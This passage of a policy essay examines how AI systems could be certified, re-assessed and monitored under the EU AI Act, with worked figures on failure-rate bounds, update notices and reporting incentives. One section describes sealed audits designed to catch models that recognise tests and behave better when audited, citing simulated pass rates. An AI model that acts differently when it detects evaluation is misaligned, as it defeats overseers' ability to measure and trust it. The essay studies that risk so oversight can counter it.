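
where τ is the authority's threshold. With a threshold of 70, a system that scores 90, 85, 80, 95 and 60 fails, although its average is 82. As written, the rule has a flaw. Saparning defines R as expected harm and E as the size of the effects on others, so a more dangerous system would find it easier to pass. Both scores need reversing.

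Revocation can also do damage, because people still need the work done. deVadoss compares a system that fails at a rate p<sub>1</sub> with a fallback, such as human staff, that fails at a lower rate p<sub>f</sub> and costs an extra f per task, measured in units of one failure. Switching to the fallback reduces the total loss only if

f < p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>f</sub>.

If the system fails in 20% of cases and staff in 1%, switching to staff is worthwhile as long as the extra cost per task is below 19% of the cost of a failure. A regulator who counts only failures would favour the switch whatever the extra cost. For an unplanned ability, there is often a milder option than switching to staff. For example, the authority could let the supplier keep forecasting on condition that nobody can export the forecasts for single households.

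### Permissions that widen with evidence

Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues propose in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022) that a system be approved for specific uses in specific contexts, and that the list of approved combinations be revised as evidence accumulates. They compare this to how the FDA first approves a drug for limited uses and only later for broader ones.

Testing has three stages, and a system can move back as well as forward. In the first, engineers check the design in a laboratory or a mathematical model. In the second, they run the system under tight control in realistic surroundings and put it in difficult situations to find out where it fails. In the third, customers use it for the approved pairs while the developer monitors it closely. The developer also looks for cases in which the system works as designed but its users wanted something else.

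Their example is a delivery drone that has to land wherever it is if it loses its wireless connection, and might come down on a delivery robot. They model the flight as a series of steps, each with some chance of losing the signal. With invented figures, say the chance per step is 0.1% in a suburb and 2% among concrete buildings, a flight has 50 steps, and a robot is underneath in 1% of forced landings. The risk per flight is then

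(1 − 0.999<sup>50</sup>) × 0.01 ≈ 0.05%

in the suburb and about 0.64% in the city. A regulator with a limit of 0.1% would approve only the suburb. The designer could then propose that the drone land on roofs, away from the robots, and apply again for the city.

This design excludes unapproved uses even if nobody has discovered that the model is capable of them. If the electricity supplier has permission to use the model only for forecasting and fault-finding, it may not use it to time sales calls, whether or not the assessor knew the model could do that. It also may not connect the model to a new data source if the approved context specifies the sources. In their 2024 chapter, Bakirtzis and colleagues add that the overseer should be able to narrow or revoke permissions when new risks appear.

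A list of approved uses could slow down harmless ideas, and it would not stop a salesperson from looking at a chart without asking anyone. The delay is easier to justify for a drone than for a spreadsheet, so regulators could require prior approval only for uses that affect individuals and a log entry for the rest. The log would not stop the salesperson either, but it would make it harder for the company to turn the habit into a policy unnoticed.

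### A measured failure rate

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate but doesn't set a maximum error rate. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority set an acceptable failure rate, δ, and the range of conditions it applies to. The developer would then test the system statistically, without needing access to the model's internals.

They illustrate this with an emergency brake that recognises pedestrians in camera images. The authority spreads the permitted risk over conditions such as glare, a scratched lens and noise from an ageing sensor:

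ω<sub>1</sub>P<sub>1</sub> + ω<sub>2</sub>P<sub>2</sub> + ω<sub>3</sub>P<sub>3</sub> ≤ δ,

where ω<sub>i</sub> is how often condition i occurs and P<sub>i</sub> is the failure rate under it. For instance, glare in 5% of driving with a failure rate of 0.2% uses up as much of the budget as scratches in 1% of driving with a failure rate of 1%.

The developer makes many slightly altered copies of each test image and estimates from the network's scores how often it would get a copy wrong. Averaging over n images gives an estimate p̄. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, adds a margin for chance:

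true failure rate ≤ p̄ + √(ln(1/α) / 2n),

which holds with a probability of at least 1 − α. With 10,000 images and α = 1%, the margin is 1.5 percentage points.

Levy and Perl suggest holding the brake to aviation's limit of one in a billion. Even if p̄ were zero, reducing the margin to that level would take about 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> images, or 73,000 years at a million images a second. They acknowledge that the bound is conservative, and they report no test of a real brake. The method also assumes that the network's scores follow a normal curve, after rescaling if necessary. In one check on text with typing errors, that assumption often failed, yet the estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of the exact answer. That is accurate enough for a limit of 1%, but an error of that size is 1.7 million times the one-in-a-billion limit.

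deVadoss treats conformance as a failure rate for one exact configuration and a declared mix of uses, with a stated confidence and an end date. An auditor checks n cases and finds k failures. The upper bound U is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of only α:

Σ<sub>i=0…k</sub> C(n, i) U<sup>i</sup> (1 − U)<sup>n−i</sup> = α.

With no failures and α = 5%, this gives the rule of three. In deVadoss's simulations, the limit on the failure rate is 5%, α is 2.5% and the auditor checks 400 cases. The system passes with at most 11 failures, although a failure rate of exactly 5% would produce 20 on average. The certificate expires after a set number of further cases, or earlier if monitoring raises an alarm or anyone changes the model, prompts, tools or memory.

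The audit can also work on models that recognise when they are being tested. Before the system handles any cases, the auditor randomly selects some to audit and publishes the selection in encrypted form. Once the system has handled every case, the auditor reveals the selection and judges those cases. The system cannot behave better on the audited cases, because nothing distinguishes them from the others when they arrive. In one simulation, a system with a true failure rate of 6% failed 60% less often whenever it recognised an audit. If it recognised every audited case in an ordinary audit, it passed 74% of the time. It passed the audit with the encrypted selection 0.2% of the time.

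All these figures come from simulations. The audits also need someone independent to judge the sampled cases. An acceptable average failure rate can hide a much higher rate in a small group. If the system fails 15% of customers in a group that makes up 1% of the total, and 2% of everyone else, a 400-case audit still passes it 85% of the time. A separate guarantee for that group would require about 31,200 cases.

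The main limitation for unplanned abilities is that somebody has to define the failure. If "reveals that a home is empty" counts as one, a sealed audit of the supplier's chatbot would check for it on the prompts that staff really send, including ones nobody had thought of at the first assessment. Without such a definition, the forecaster could have a valid bound on its error in kilowatt-hours and still reveal who is ill.

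### Whether it is still the same system

Ending the certificate at every change of configuration is clear but harsh, because fixing a typing error in a prompt would be enough. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, adapts a philosophical account of when an artefact remains the same thing. A system persists if three things stay the same:

- its function
- its trustworthiness profile, meaning the list of requirements for working properly and how to measure each one
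- its trustworthiness level, a grade calculated from those measurements.

An update might let an electricity model read consumption every minute without changing its function. Its forecasts might then separate empty homes from occupied ones with an AUC of 0.9, up from 0.55. If the profile covers only forecasting errors and missed faults, the model still counts as the same system and its certificate stands. If the profile also limits what the forecasts may reveal about a household, the grade drops and the provider needs a new assessment. So Ferrario's rule can catch an acquired ability, provided the profile already includes a measurement that detects it.

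The rule leads to a different result for a latent ability. If the AUC was 0.9 from the first day and nobody measured it, the model is still the same system, and its grade was always wrong. The authority should then correct the original certificate rather than treat the model as a new product.

Ferrario suggests combining the measurements into a few broad levels, so that a small dip in one doesn't trigger a reassessment. That makes sense for a brief loss of accuracy. But if accurate forecasts can offset a leak of private facts, the combined level hides the change that matters here. Saparning's rule avoids this by requiring every score to pass on its own.

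The same test can also compare two copies of a system at the same time. A provider may sell its forecaster to a dozen suppliers, in some cases under another brand. When one supplier's analyst finds the pattern, an authority has to decide whether the finding holds for the other copies. According to Ferrario, the AI Act has no criterion for this when a system is not part of a regulated product. Under the proposed criterion, the finding would apply to every copy with the same purpose, profile and current level, whatever its name.

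### Announcing updates and adding up small ones

Most updates are too small to require a new assessment but may still matter to the people who use the system. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes a hypothetical tool that helps emergency doctors decide where to treat stroke patients. After eight months, new scanner software changes the images, so the provider retrains the model. Its average accuracy improves slightly, but it now makes different recommendations for some elderly patients. Four days later, a junior doctor who doesn't know about the change relies on the tool when deciding to keep a patient under observation, and the patient gets worse. The provider can show that the update was within the approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff on the original version.

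Announcing every update would not help, because busy doctors would stop reading the notices. Ferrario and Hatherley would require a notice only when the system has moved far enough from its state at deployment. With measurements m<sub>i</sub>, a simple version of the rule is

tell users if Σ |m<sub>i</sub>(now) − m<sub>i</sub>(at deployment)| > ε.

If sensitivity rises by one point, false alarms fall by one and transfers of patients over 75 rise by twelve, the sizes of the changes add up to 14, which exceeds a threshold ε of 10. Doctors would then see one line on the screen about patients over 75, and auditors would get the full record. If the provider never measured transfers by age, the total would be 2 and no one would be notified. The provider also chooses ε, but it would have to document that choice, so an authority could hold it responsible for setting the threshold too high.

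Like the FDA's comparison of each new version with the original device, this rule also catches small changes that add up.

Regulators and industry both worry about the legal version of this problem. Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart (2024), in *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk*, interviewed three people at a medical device company, a car security expert and a British device regulator. They conclude that it is unclear how predetermined change plans would prevent a series of permitted changes from adding up to a substantial one. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check for this cumulative change, without checking each update. An agent that gains a new tool every month would then be compared with the original at least once. CERRE warns that the check would add to companies' burden. A provider that already keeps measurements from the day of deployment would have much of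 the evidence.

Providers and the companies that modify their systems also need to notify each other of changes. CERRE finds that the AI Act does not directly require a company that modifies somebody else's system to tell the original provider. If a supplier connects the forecaster to its billing records, the provider may therefore never learn that its model can now pick out customers who are short of money.

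### Limiting the ability itself

A provider could also try to ensure that the system lacks the ability. The most durable way is to give it less data, because no update can let a forecaster reveal more about a household than its input contains. If a household's daily consumption normally varies by about 3 kWh and drops by 8 kWh when everyone is away, the absence is easy to see. In the total for 100 such homes, independent variation adds up to about 30 kWh, so one family's absence is hard to detect. The supplier can still forecast the street's demand but can no longer find a faulty meter from the same data. It could instead let each meter check itself, or keep household readings in a separate system that only the repair team uses.

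Removing a private fact from a trained model is less reliable. In the experiments with faces, hospital records and X-rays, some information about race remained after researchers tried to remove it. Those experiments measured what remained soon after removal, not after months of updates, so they don't show whether removal lasts. It may not last when the private fact helps with the task. Telling empty homes from occupied ones makes a forecaster more accurate, so if the provider removes that distinction and then retrains the model for accuracy alone, the retraining will tend to restore it. The provider would have to repeat both the removal and the test with every version. When the fact helps little with the task, as with race and chest X-rays, removing it reduces accuracy less and retraining is less likely to restore it.

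Restricting outputs takes less work. The supplier could show its analysts only street totals, even if the model works with single households. The model would still encode whether a household is absent, but people without access to its internals could no longer learn this from its outputs. Someone could remove this protection by adding a button that exports household-level results, so the restriction should be a condition of the certificate and not just a software setting.

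The designs differ in how well they cover the five routes:

| Route | What would work best | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training for one target encodes another | Less data; renewal with a fresh search | Rules about changes never apply |
| Better elicitation | Renewal with current methods; sealed audits of real use | Only failures that somebody has defined count |
| Updates | Repeated tests; comparison with the version at deployment | The measurements may not cover the new ability |
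| Learning in use | A periodic check on the sum of small changes | Missing logs, or no copy of the original to compare |
| Combination | Approval of particular uses and data sources | Someone links the data outside the approved system |

### What the designs would cost

Frequent reassessment is slow. A research director at the device company told Crabtree and colleagues that a substantial change can take up to 18 months to clear if the regulator wants a clinical trial. A provider that updates its model every month would have 18 newer versions waiting by then. Some of those updates would fix faults, so strict rules can keep people on a worse system for longer. The outside assessors may also lack the skills to make the wait worthwhile. The same director said they could ask for source code but in practice check the paperwork on how the company developed it.

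Repeated testing also gives a system more chances to pass by luck. A system exactly at the permitted limit might have a 2.5% chance of passing one audit this way. If it tries 24 times, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.975<sup>24</sup>, or about 45%. deVadoss simulated three ways of handling this problem over 24 rounds, in which 70% of the versions were acceptable and the rest were exactly at the limit.

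| Method | Acceptable versions that passed | Sequences with at least one wrong pass |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the permitted error after each round | 21% | 1% |
| Repeat the same test every time | 94% | 23% |
| Earn back some permitted error with each pass | 92% | 34% |

The first method is so strict that hardly any good version passes after the fifteenth round. The third allows the most sequences with a mistake, but it is designed to keep wrong passes to a small share of all passes. That is probably the more sensible aim for a product with monthly updates. The first method is easier to defend where one wrong approval could kill people, even though it rejects good versions.

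Providers can also avoid reassessment by describing a product's purpose vaguely. The research director recalled that the company's regulatory department always asks, "Are you changing the intention for use, yes or no?" A company that has described its product as "household energy analysis" can answer no after almost any change. Ferrario therefore wants purposes that are precise enough to test, with a list of excluded uses. The European Commission's draft guidelines help a little, since they may treat a vague purpose as including high-risk uses.

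deVadoss would attach a price to misdescription. The deployer declares its mix of uses, q̂, and later pays a penalty that grows with the distance from the real mix, q:

penalty ∝ Σ (q̂<sub>i</sub> − q<sub>i</sub>)<sup>2</sup>.

If a deployer declares 100% forecasting but its actual use is 80% forecasting and 20% credit checks, the distance between declared and actual use is 0.2<sup>2</sup> + 0.2<sup>2</sup> = 0.08. In the simulations without a penalty, deployers misstated their uses so much that systems above the permitted failure rate passed 46% of the time. A heavy penalty reduced this to 0.2%. The scheme works only if somebody outside the deployer, such as its cloud provider, can see how it uses the system, and that would create a privacy problem.

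The most awkward cost is that a duty to report abilities gives companies a reason not to look for them. Suppose a thorough search costs €50,000 and has a 20% chance of finding something that then requires a €1 million reassessment. The expected cost of searching is

€50,000 + 0.2 × €1,000,000 = €250,000.

If the company doesn't search, perhaps one in four such abilities is discovered anyway, so the company's expected cost is 0.2 × 0.25 × €1,000,000 = €50,000. On cost alone, the company shouldn't search. A fine for abilities that others discover first would have to reach €4 million to change that. If a company that reports its own discovery needed only a €100,000 check of the affected part, searching would cost €70,000 on average and a fine of €400,000 would be enough.

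The figures are invented, and there seems to be little direct evidence of how strongly this incentive affects AI companies. But they suggest that reducing what companies lose by reporting honestly is at least as important as punishing failure to report. The law could also require the search, or assign it to an outsider, so that the company no longer decides whether to look. Even then, the people who sign off on a system have to know what it contains. The car security expert told Crabtree and colleagues about a braking system with roughly 20 sensors, all of which used machine learning. The safety engineers responsible for approving it had said that there was no machine learning on the vehicle.

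### Whether fixed classes are the mistake

All these designs assign each system to a class. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, regards that as the underlying error, because harm comes from how models, companies, customers and rules affect each other. A low-risk model can do serious damage once a company builds it into a larger decision. Companies also adapt to the categories. They may split a product into parts that each fall below the threshold, or push the risky step onto a customer, so that harm moves to where nobody is measuring it. Paz thinks more detailed classes would not solve this.

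Paz proposes that regulators map who is involved, what each of them gains and how their decisions affect one another, then simulate a rule before adopting it and revise it afterwards. For the electricity model, such a map would show the sales and credit departments next to the analyst, and might have prompted someone to ask what those departments would do with the forecasts. But a small software company couldn't use the map to find out whether it needs an assessment before it can sell its product. Companies need to know this in advance, and courts need a rule they can apply. Paz argues mainly from the theory of complex systems, and doesn't reject risk assessment altogether.

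The criticism is strongest for systems outside the high-risk class. The electricity forecaster has no compulsory certificate, so there is nothing for the law to renew, narrow or revoke. A modest response would keep the classes for deciding who needs an assessment before sale, and add one duty for every class. A company that discovers its system can reveal something sensitive about people would have to record the discovery and tell the provider, who would pass it on to other customers. Other companies that run the same model would then learn about the analyst's chart, even if the model's class never changed.
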